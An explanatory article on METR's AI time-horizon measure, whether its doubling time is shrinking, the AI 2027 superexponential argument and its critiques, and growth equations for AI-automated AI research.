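# Does automating AI research make AI progress faster than exponential, and how should a forecaster update on a shorter doubling time?

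## Time horizons, doubling times and faster-than-exponential growth

The *time horizon* of an AI system is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has used it since to track the best models. The *doubling time* is the calendar time in which the time horizon of the best systems doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put it at seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. Later data have stayed closer to four months than seven.

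People who accept both numbers still disagree about how to interpret them. If AI progress moved once from a slow steady rate to a faster steady rate, a forecaster should shorten the remaining wait in proportion and make no further adjustment. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential, or *superexponential*, and any forecast that assumes a constant rate will predict dates that are too late. One possible cause of such growth is that AI systems, which already do part of the work of AI research, have begun to speed up the field. Others doubt that METR's chart is much of a guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks there than extrapolations of the chart imply.

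### How METR builds a time horizon

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, and the harder one that replaces it has a different scale, so the scores don't form one long trend line. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR set out to solve this problem. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did so in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by placing every task on one scale, the time it takes a person to complete.

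Their suite held 170 tasks. Sixty-six of these take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take from one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from the benchmark RE-Bench.

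To determine how long tasks take people, METR drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. It took each task's length to be the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the average. For 21 tasks it had no timings, so its researchers estimated the length.

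AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here means a language model plus a *scaffold*, the surrounding software that lets the model run commands, see the results and try again. A program scored each attempt, and METR turned the scores into plain successes and failures. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success $p$ to the human time $t$ for the task:

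$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each agent, $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which $p$ is 0.8 on the same curve.

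Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose the factor is five and a model has a 50% horizon of one hour. The model then succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length, the model also succeeds on 20% of five-hour tasks. Models therefore regularly finish tasks well beyond their 50% horizon.

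The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, using only the models that led the field when they came out, and fit a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line means exponential growth. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Along the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and the 80% horizon doubles at almost the same rate. The researchers trust this slope more than any one model's horizon. If the tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy or hard for AI, every model's measured horizon shifts in the same direction, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope much.

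METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can run unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Finally, a long task must be more than a series of unrelated short ones, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

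The "skilled person" in the definition is also closer to a new contractor than to an experienced employee. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. Second Thoughts points out that performance on other kinds of work might improve more slowly. A doubling time of seven or four months therefore describes self-contained technical tasks, and applying it to other work assumes that performance there improves at the same rate.

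### From doubling times to waiting times

A doubling time of $D$ months multiplies the horizon by $2^{12/D}$ each year, which is about 3.3 when $D$ is 7 and 8 when $D$ is 4.

Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI will reach a time horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours. A new employee takes roughly a month to settle in and start producing something of value, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background of a job as a person does. Getting from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes $\log_2 167$, or about 7.4, doublings, which is about 52 months at seven months per doubling and 30 months at four. Leading models reached the one-hour mark in early 2025, so they would reach one month in the middle of 2029 at the slower rate and in the second half of 2027 at the faster rate. These dates are close to those that Kwa and colleagues got from their own two trend lines.

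Errors in the doubling time shift these forecasts far more than errors in the horizon itself. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At their then estimate of 218 days per doubling, models would reach one-month tasks 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would slip by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, but by 4.8 years if the true doubling time were twice as long. This is why the shift in doubling time from seven months to four has drawn more attention than the large uncertainties in individual models' horizons.

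### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, however short. Eightfold growth every year is very fast but still exponential. Growth is superexponential only if the doubling time keeps falling.

The simplest case is one in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, the next takes $Dr$, the one after that $Dr^2$, and so on. The time for $n$ doublings is the sum of this series:

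$$T_n = D + Dr + Dr^2 + \dots + Dr^{n-1} = \frac{D(1 - r^n)}{1 - r}$$

As $n$ grows, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $D/(1-r)$, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last ($r = 0.9$), that limit is 70 months when the first doubling takes seven months, and 40 months when it takes four. The table gives the wait in months for 7.4 doublings at several values of $r$, applying the same formula to a fractional number of doublings.

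| Ratio r | 1 hour to 167 hours, first doubling 7 months | 1 hour to 167 hours, first doubling 4 months | Limit, first doubling 7 months | Limit, first doubling 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 52 | 30 | none | none |
| 0.95 | 44 | 25 | 140 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 22 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 16 | 35 | 20 |

An infinite time horizon means that the system can complete tasks of any length that people can complete, at the stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues stress that this is far from unlimited ability. A real trend also need not follow the formula all the way to its limit.

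Over the next few years, a one-time drop in the doubling time can increase time horizons more than a steady shrinkage. With a constant four-month doubling time, the horizon grows from one hour to one month in 30 months. With a doubling time that starts at seven months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling, the same growth takes 38 months. The shrinking path catches up only after about 13 doublings, when the horizon is about 8,000 hours, or four working years, and then pulls ahead very quickly.

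A mild superexponential and a single jump in the growth rate are also hard to tell apart from one comparison of doubling times. Under the formula, the doubling time falls by $1 - r$ months per month. With $r = 0.9$, a fall from seven months to four takes 30 months and about five doublings. A forecaster who sees a doubling time of seven months in an early period and four in a later one therefore can't tell which of the two produced the fall. Kwa and colleagues tried fitting a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, to the data from 2019 to early 2025, and it fitted poorly. An exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation. They declined to fit more flexible curves because, with a dozen models, such curves would mostly have fitted the noise. This test could easily have missed an acceleration that began only at the end of the series.

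### What could lie behind a fall from seven months to four

Both the seven-month and the four-month doubling times were in METR's data from the start, in different stretches of it, although talk of a "fall" suggests that one figure came after the other. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein recalls that his colleague Ben West drew the first version of the graph in December 2024, probably from that year's models alone, and that it showed a four-month doubling time. METR then added older models to see how far back the trend went, and the doubling time over the longer period was seven months.

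Progress may have moved to a faster exponential and stayed there. Rein guesses, with very low confidence, that growth is still exponential, now with a doubling time of four months. A plausible cause is a change in training. Around 2024, developers began to train models with reinforcement learning on the outcomes of long chains of actions, which rewards a model for finishing a task and so teaches it to persist and correct its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues think this may explain the faster growth, but they also suggest that it may have produced only a one-time set of easy gains. In that case, the doubling time would lengthen again once those gains ran out.

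The way time horizons are defined could also make them grow faster than exponentially, even if AI improves at a steady pace. If AI ever matches skilled people on tasks of every length, its horizon becomes infinite, and a measure that reaches infinity at a finite date must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. The analysis found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Leading models crossed most of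 that flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so some of the rapid growth around 2024 may come from the scale rather than from faster progress in AI. This effect would be temporary, so it gives no reason to expect lasting faster-than-exponential growth.

The most consequential possibility is feedback from *AI research automation*, in which AI systems do work that human AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do. *Software progress* means improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that give more capability from the same computing power. *Effective compute* is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from software progress. If a company trains its next model with four times the computing power and methods three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. AI that speeds up software progress makes effective compute grow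 faster, which yields better AI, which speeds up software progress again. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on how much research relies on things AI labour cannot supply, above all computing power for experiments.

The timing is evidence against feedback from automated AI research as the original cause of the shift. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation once horizons reached tens of hours, but the models that set the four-month doubling time in 2024 had horizons of less than one hour. Feedback is a much more plausible cause of the later acceleration. METR investigated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and it attributed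 most of the acceleration to AI.

The estimates are also noisy. The 2024–2025 trend in the original paper rested on seven models, and Rein himself calls it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate line segments to ten or 15 points. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. For models from 2023 onwards, METR (2026) got 165 days with its first task suite and 131 days with an enlarged one. Estimates for the best models are very imprecise because few tasks in the suite are too hard for them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, and cites METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less could have moved the estimate from about 14 hours to eight or 20. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

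Uncertainty in the human times seems too small a source of error to explain the drop in doubling time from seven months to four, a cut of 43%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this uncertainty, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The horizons of individual models changed considerably, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The check could not account for the possibility that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would distort the scale itself.

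These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If the shift was a one-time change, the doubling time should settle near four months or drift back up. If the measure curves, the doubling time should keep falling while progress on measures that don't use human time as their scale continues at a steady pace. If AI is speeding up its own development, progress on those other measures should speed up too, and there should be signs inside AI companies that AI labour is the reason. If the shift was mostly noise, testing more models on better tasks should bring the estimate back towards seven months.

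How far a forecaster should update on a four-month doubling time depends partly on the forecaster's prior. A *prior* is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* connects the two, and is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Two people can agree on the likelihood ratio and still reach very different posteriors, because one thought feedback was likely before seeing the evidence and the other thought it was far-fetched.

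*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a prior about trends enters a forecast. In mid-January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, raised her median to 24 hours to allow for the chance that the recent rate was faster, and her 80th percentile was around 40. A four-month doubling time would also take the horizon from five hours to 40 in a year, so her forecast implied only about a one-in-five chance that progress would match or beat that faster trend. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

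## The argument that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially

In March 2025, soon after METR published its time-horizon paper, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that time horizons must eventually grow faster than the paper's exponential trend. Kokotajlo was the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario published the following month in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. He imagined an AI that reliably completes tasks that take professionals ten years. If the doubling time stayed constant, that AI would need four more doublings, perhaps two more years, before it could do 160-year tasks. Kokotajlo found this absurd, because whatever lets a system carry out a ten-year project should also let it carry out a 160-year one, so at some point the horizon must jump to tasks of any length.

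Kokotajlo also proposed a mechanism. If an AI succeeds on tasks up to some length and fails on longer ones, it must lack some skill that only the longer tasks need. AI lacks only a finite number of human skills. Many of these start to matter on short tasks and very few matter only on long ones, and he guessed that tasks longer than a few years require no further skills. Suppose that going from six-minute to one-hour tasks takes 12 new skills, while going from one-day to ten-day tasks, also a tenfold increase, takes three. An AI that learns one skill a month then needs a year for the first increase but only three months for the second, so its time horizon grows faster than exponentially even though it learns at a constant rate.

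Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling takes about 10% less calendar time than the one before. He and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, calculated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches professionals on tasks of any length, would then arrive in 2028.

This argument does not depend on AI research being automated. Kokotajlo listed automation separately as a further reason to expect acceleration, and the rising cost of computing power and data as a reason to expect a slowdown. Someone can therefore accept the argument while thinking that AI will never speed up its own development, or reject it and still expect automated research to accelerate the trend.

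### What an infinite time horizon would mean

A physicist commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, objected that a finite system can't do infinitely long tasks. An engineer might work for 40 years and spend a quarter of that time on software engineering, so the longest task one person can complete is about ten years of work. An AI that reliably does ten-year tasks is therefore already superhuman, and its horizon can keep growing exponentially to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years without becoming infinite. Chess engines likewise passed the best human players long ago and have kept improving, but their ratings are still finite.

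METR's scale only compares AI with people, so the jump matters only up to human level. If someone had tracked chess programs by how long a grandmaster must think per move to beat the best one, that number would have risen steadily until shortly after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. It would then have become infinite, because no amount of thinking would have been enough to win. A direct measure of playing strength would have shown no jump. A time horizon can therefore become infinite even when progress is steady and ability is limited.

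A toy model that the AI Futures Project offered in reply makes this more precise. Let a person achieve $h_0 + ht$ in time $t$, and let an AI achieve $a_0 + at$. The AI starts ahead because it knows more off the top of its head ($a_0 > h_0$), but it gains less from extra time ($a < h$). The person overtakes it at

$$t^* = \frac{a_0 - h_0}{h - a}$$

and this crossing point plays the role of the time horizon. If the AI's head start is 1 and $h$ is 1, the crossing comes at 2 when $a$ is 0.5, at 4 when $a$ is 0.75 and at 8 when $a$ is 0.875. Each doubling needs half as much improvement in $a$ as the one before, so steady improvement sends the horizon to infinity at a finite date. This only works if $a$ actually reaches $h$. If AI closed half of the remaining gap every year, the horizon would double every year forever, which is a plain exponential. The physicist also doubted the straight lines,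 because AI performance tends to rise only with the logarithm of computing time and then hit a ceiling.

Part of the disagreement is about what the length of a task means. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, distinguish the time a task takes people from its intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps. An AI that can do everything people can do, at a high enough success rate, has an infinite horizon in human time, even though some tasks may always be too difficult for any AI. Unlike METR, they also require the AI to be as fast as people and to use no more than its share of computing power.

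An AI with better long-term skills than people might still become less reliable as tasks get longer. Lifland and colleagues consider whether this would keep its horizon finite by imagining human coders who work 100 times faster than normal. Suppose such a coder has a 2% chance of success per attempt but can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and recognise a success. The chance that at least one attempt works is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, above the 80% threshold that their forecasts use. They conclude that a finite horizon is possible but much less likely.

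If superintelligent AI had a finite horizon of, say, a million years, they are less sure whether growth would be superexponential. They suggest it might be, because an exponential that roughly fits the past data would not reach that horizon by the time they expect superintelligence. The strength of this argument depends on the doubling time. Going from 16 hours to a million working years takes about 27 doublings, which is 16 years at seven months each but only nine years at four months. At the four-month rate, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in the late 2030s could expect both a million-year horizon and plain exponential growth.

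METR's scale also handles very long tasks poorly because it counts only the times of people who succeed. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, so we can't say that a skilled mathematician can do it in seven years. An AI that succeeded at half of all tasks that someone has completed in ten years might already outperform nearly everyone. This supports the physicist's view that some finite horizon is enough for AGI, although nobody knows how long that horizon is.

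### Whether the curve bends now or later

Even if time horizons must eventually become infinite, that is little help in forecasting the next few years. Part of Kokotajlo's argument is that an exponential never reaches infinity, that AGI has an infinite horizon and that AGI will arrive, so the trend must speed up. One reader replied that this gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. Someone who had thought a one-month horizon was enough for AGI would now have to wait for a longer one, and should expect AGI later. Someone who already thought AGI needed an infinite horizon would learn nothing new. Justifying an earlier date requires an independent reason to think doublings get easier, and the only one given here is the argument about skills.

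Lifland's version of the argument centres on what he calls long-horizon agency: making and revising plans, breaking problems down, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills help repeatedly within a long task and carry over from one long task to another. Short tasks depend more on specialist knowledge, which an AI has to learn piece by piece. Lifland therefore expects doubling the time horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years to take less effective compute than doubling it from one minute to two.

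He guesses that the effect becomes substantial when horizons reach between weeks and months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise treats strongly superexponential growth as plausible at around one month. Superexponential growth could begin earlier for software tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that such tasks demand less general ability because an AI can more easily spot its mistakes and recover from them. If these guesses are right, the drop in doubling time to four months in 2024, when horizons were under an hour, came too early to be the effect Kokotajlo predicts.

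The argument about skills also has weaknesses. An AI may acquire a skill gradually, improving from half of human ability to 60%, 70% and beyond, rather than all at once. Long tasks also offer less to learn from. Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist and critic of AI 2027, suggests that an amateur could do a one-week programming job by following tutorials, whereas a one-year job takes someone with years of experience. If training examples become scarcer as tasks get longer, AI might not learn the remaining skills at a constant rate, and later doublings could take longer.

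One sign that time horizons are about to grow faster than exponentially would be a flattening of the curve that relates success rate to task length. As long as success keeps falling with length at the same rate, every model has a finite horizon. The horizon can become infinite only if the curve flattens until success stays above the threshold on even the longest tasks. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland predicts this flattening but says it doesn't seem to be happening yet.

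### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

AI 2027 came with a model that forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland gave a 45% weight to exponential growth in time horizons, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, as Kokotajlo had suggested.

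Titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so all further doublings fit into 45 months, after which the formula stops giving meaningful numbers. That limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When another critic changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder. Titotal also objected that the 10% was a fixed number with little justification, despite being one of the most influential in the model, and that the curve fitted past horizons badly.

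Lifland and colleagues reply that the difficulty of the next doubling should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so by the model's own rule the doubling time at that point would be about 16 years rather than 4.5 months. This is a fair defence of the formula, but the date at which the horizon becomes infinite still depends on the present doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, and that rate was a guess.

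Lifland and colleagues accepted some of the other criticisms. The poor fit to past data came largely from a bug in how the model phased in the effect of AI on research speed, and fixing it made the median date nine months later. Along with corrections from another critic and from the group itself, the changes moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The superexponential curve matched past horizons much better after the bug fix, but the group attributed this partly to luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

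They still defend superexponential growth and now think that 45% was too little weight for it. In the 2026 interview, Lifland gave it about 90%.

### How one parameter moves the forecast by two decades

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the group's next model, which forecasts an easier milestone, the *Automated Coder*. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model extrapolates METR's time-horizon trend over effective compute instead of calendar time, because investment, chip supply and research staff can't keep growing at their present rates. This also separates Kokotajlo's argument from the effects of automating AI research, which the model handles elsewhere.

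A single parameter, $d$, represents the argument. Each doubling of the horizon takes $d$ times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before, so $d$ works like the ratio $r$ in the formula for shrinking doubling times, but with effective compute in place of calendar time. Growth is exponential in the logarithm of effective compute when $d$ is 1, superexponential when it is lower and subexponential when it is higher. Lifland's median estimate is 0.92, which means each doubling takes 8% fewer tenfold increases than the last. Users can set their own value.

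How much $d$ matters depends on the horizon an Automated Coder needs, which is also disputed. Kokotajlo has asked whether the 80% horizon needed is one month or 100 years, and Lifland estimates about 125 years. The table shows how much effective compute each threshold requires, starting from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes and counting 2,000 working hours to the year. The unit is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute that the first doubling of the horizon requires.

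| Value of d | To a one-month horizon | To a 125-year horizon | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10.4 | 30.9 | never |
| 1 (exponential) | 8.6 | 19.1 | never |
| 0.95 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 0.92 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 10 |

Lowering $d$ from 1 to 0.92 cuts the requirement by about a quarter if an Automated Coder needs a one-month time horizon, and by almost half if it needs 125 years. The gap is even wider in calendar time, because the model's projected growth in compute and research staff slows in later years.

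In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measurements, METR accepts that there is a "good argument" for an infinite horizon, but warns that changing $d$ alone can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. A month later, METR's Thomas Kwa gave a range of 2028 to 2049 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He suspects time horizons are too poorly defined to determine $d$. One commentator who set $d$ to 1 got 2042. For comparison, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved earlier by only about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

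Kokotajlo's own settings make the forecast less sensitive to whether growth is faster than exponential. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he reports that assuming purely exponential growth delays his Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes that the recent doubling time of about four months will last, the date moves up to 2030, so a lasting change to a faster exponential makes up for most of that delay. However, he doubts that he can change the growth assumption while holding everything else fixed, because it would also change what horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs.

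Kwa's simpler model doesn't use time horizons, so it doesn't depend on superexponential growth in them. Its median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research and development is 2032. A forecaster can therefore reject Kokotajlo's argument without pushing that date back to the 2040s.

### Why past data barely constrain the parameter

Titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's early data, each with three adjustable parameters. One had the form used in AI 2027, and in its best fit each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last, close to the 8% that Lifland later chose. The other curve's growth rate also kept rising but never became infinite. Both curves fitted the early data almost equally well, but by 2030 the AI 2027 curve gave an infinite time horizon, while the other gave one of a few months.

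New models provide limited evidence about whether growth is faster than exponential, because their measured time horizons are so imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans more than three doublings.

Lifland therefore set $d$ largely by intuition. He first estimated how hard doublings would be at different horizons, then checked what value of $d$ his estimates implied and looked for a simple curve that roughly matched them. The curve he chose bends more at short horizons, relative to long ones, than his estimates suggested. He relied less on past data, using it mainly to rule out extreme values such as 0.7. In the AXRP interview, he says it would be "a bit cheating" to cite the recent speed-up as support, since he would expect an eventual bend without it.

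When the model came out in December 2025, Kokotajlo, too, leaned against reading the speed-up as the start of superexponential growth. Progress had also accelerated on other benchmarks, where his argument doesn't predict that scores will grow superexponentially. He thought reinforcement learning was a more likely cause, and companies couldn't keep scaling it up at the same pace once it made up most of their training compute. He still considered it plausible, though not likely, that the superexponential growth had begun. So two of the argument's main proponents gave little weight to the fall in doubling time from seven months to four as evidence for the argument.

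AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045 with equal justification. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extrapolate and what its levels mean. Time horizons may not provide that trend for much longer, because longer tasks cost far more to create and to time people on. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely stopped measuring horizons by 2027, so no one could tell whether horizons were approaching infinity or still growing exponentially. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, if the data existed.

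## Growth models of AI research that AI itself speeds up

The case for superexponential growth from automating AI research depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Better AI adds research labour, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Most attempts to compare these effects adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies.

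### The feedback loop as an equation

Let $S$ be the level of AI software, which doubles when developers can get the same capability from half the training compute. In a Jones-style model, $S$ grows at the rate

$$g = L^{a}\,C^{1-a}\,S^{-b}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute. If $a$ is ½, quadrupling the labour doubles the growth rate. The exponent $b$ sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If $b$ is 1, a doubling of $S$ halves the growth rate unless researchers get more labour or compute to make up for it.

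Now let AI multiply labour by $S^f$. If $f$ is 1, the effective amount of labour doubles whenever $S$ does. Putting $L S^f$ in place of $L$ gives

$$g = L^{a}\,C^{1-a}\,S^{af-b}$$

Suppose a company stops hiring people and buying chips, so that only $S$ can change. If $af$ is greater than $b$, every improvement raises the growth rate and growth is superexponential. Each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{b-af}$ times as long as the one before, so $S$ reaches infinity at a finite date. In AI 2027's model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If time horizons rose in proportion to $S$, this would correspond to $af$ exceeding $b$ by only 0.15.

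If $af$ equals $b$, the two effects cancel and software grows exponentially, with no extra people or chips. If $af$ is smaller than $b$, growth fades. After $t$ years its rate is

$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1+(b-af)\,g_0\,t}$$

where $g_0$ is the rate at the start. Take $a = ½$, $b = 1$ and a starting rate of 1 per year. Without help from AI, the growth rate halves after one year. With $f = 1$ it halves after two years, so AI delays the slowdown without preventing it.

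The ratio $k = af/b$ therefore measures the strength of the loop, and the threshold for runaway growth is $k = 1$.

### When people and computing power keep growing

AI companies do keep hiring and buying chips. Let human labour grow at rate $n$ and experiment compute at rate $c$. Taking logarithms of the growth equation and differentiating gives the rate at which $g$ itself changes:

$$\frac{1}{g}\frac{dg}{dt} = an + (1-a)c - (b-af)\,g$$

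Below the threshold, $g$ rises while the last term is small and falls while it is large, so it settles where the right-hand side is zero:

$$g^* = \frac{an+(1-a)c}{b-af}$$

This is a constant rate, so growth is exponential again. Without AI's contribution the denominator would be $b$, so the loop raises the long-run growth rate by a factor of $1/(1-k)$. A weak loop can therefore speed up exponential growth without ever producing lasting superexponential growth.

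A fall in doubling time from seven months to four is a speed-up of 7/4. If horizon growth tracked software progress alone, a lasting speed-up of that size would require $k = 1 - 4/7$, so $af$ would be about 43% of $b$. But time horizons also depend on training compute. If software accounted for 60% of the old growth and training compute kept its old pace, software progress would have to become 2.25 times as fast to produce the same speed-up. That would require a $k$ of about 56%, still well short of the threshold.

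The move to the new rate takes time. Suppose inputs grow at 1.15 per year, roughly what Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply, and AI begins contributing at a strength of 43%. A doubling time of seven months then falls to 5.0 months after one year, 4.3 after two and 4.1 after three. Someone who fitted a curve to the first two years might well extrapolate to an infinite horizon, but the doubling time would then level off on its own. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is therefore weaker evidence for superexponential growth than it first appears, because a feedback loop below the threshold also produces a period of acceleration.

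### Estimates of the loop's strength

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to estimate the returns to software research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. These returns equal $1/b$ in the equation. If they are 2, doubling research input eventually quadruples $S$. One of Ho and Whitfill's measures of research input was the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges also included values below 1.

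Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, partly because ideas cross between fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. As continuous annual rates, they put growth at about 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, on the reasoning that a company in a competitive market divides its research money in proportion to what each input contributes. Software progress had been roughly steady, so the steady-state formula gives

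$$\frac{1}{b} = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.95$$

This is close to 1, but it is the return to doubling both labour and compute, and automation adds only labour. With a labour exponent of about one third, and AI labour that grows in proportion to $S$, the strength of the loop is about 0.32. Counting compute as an input likewise cuts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to about a third, which puts every central estimate below the threshold. A loop of strength 0.32 would still raise software growth by almost half in the long run. If horizons tracked software alone, this would shorten a seven-month doubling time to a little under five months.

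Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the same threshold and also discounts for parallel workers who duplicate each other's effort. In its published calculator, if the strength is 1.6 and AI has already doubled the pace of research, the equivalent amount of research labour grows almost a thousandfold in 12 months. Most of Ho and Whitfill's uncertainty ranges before the compute discount include 1.6, so their data alone can't rule out such an outcome.

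These numbers rest on thin evidence. One reader of Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses from five lab employees, and worried that people would mistake the model's formality for evidence. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that they left out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than company research, so the true returns may be higher. They also acknowledge assuming a constant rate of software progress, although reasoning models may have raised it.

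Jones designed the equation for a setting where the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year, whereas an AI workforce might grow by orders of magnitude. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of researchers would finish all of AI research in five minutes. It also treats smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of AI. This may understate the strength of the feedback loop, since no number of copies of GPT-2 would have invented a better training method.

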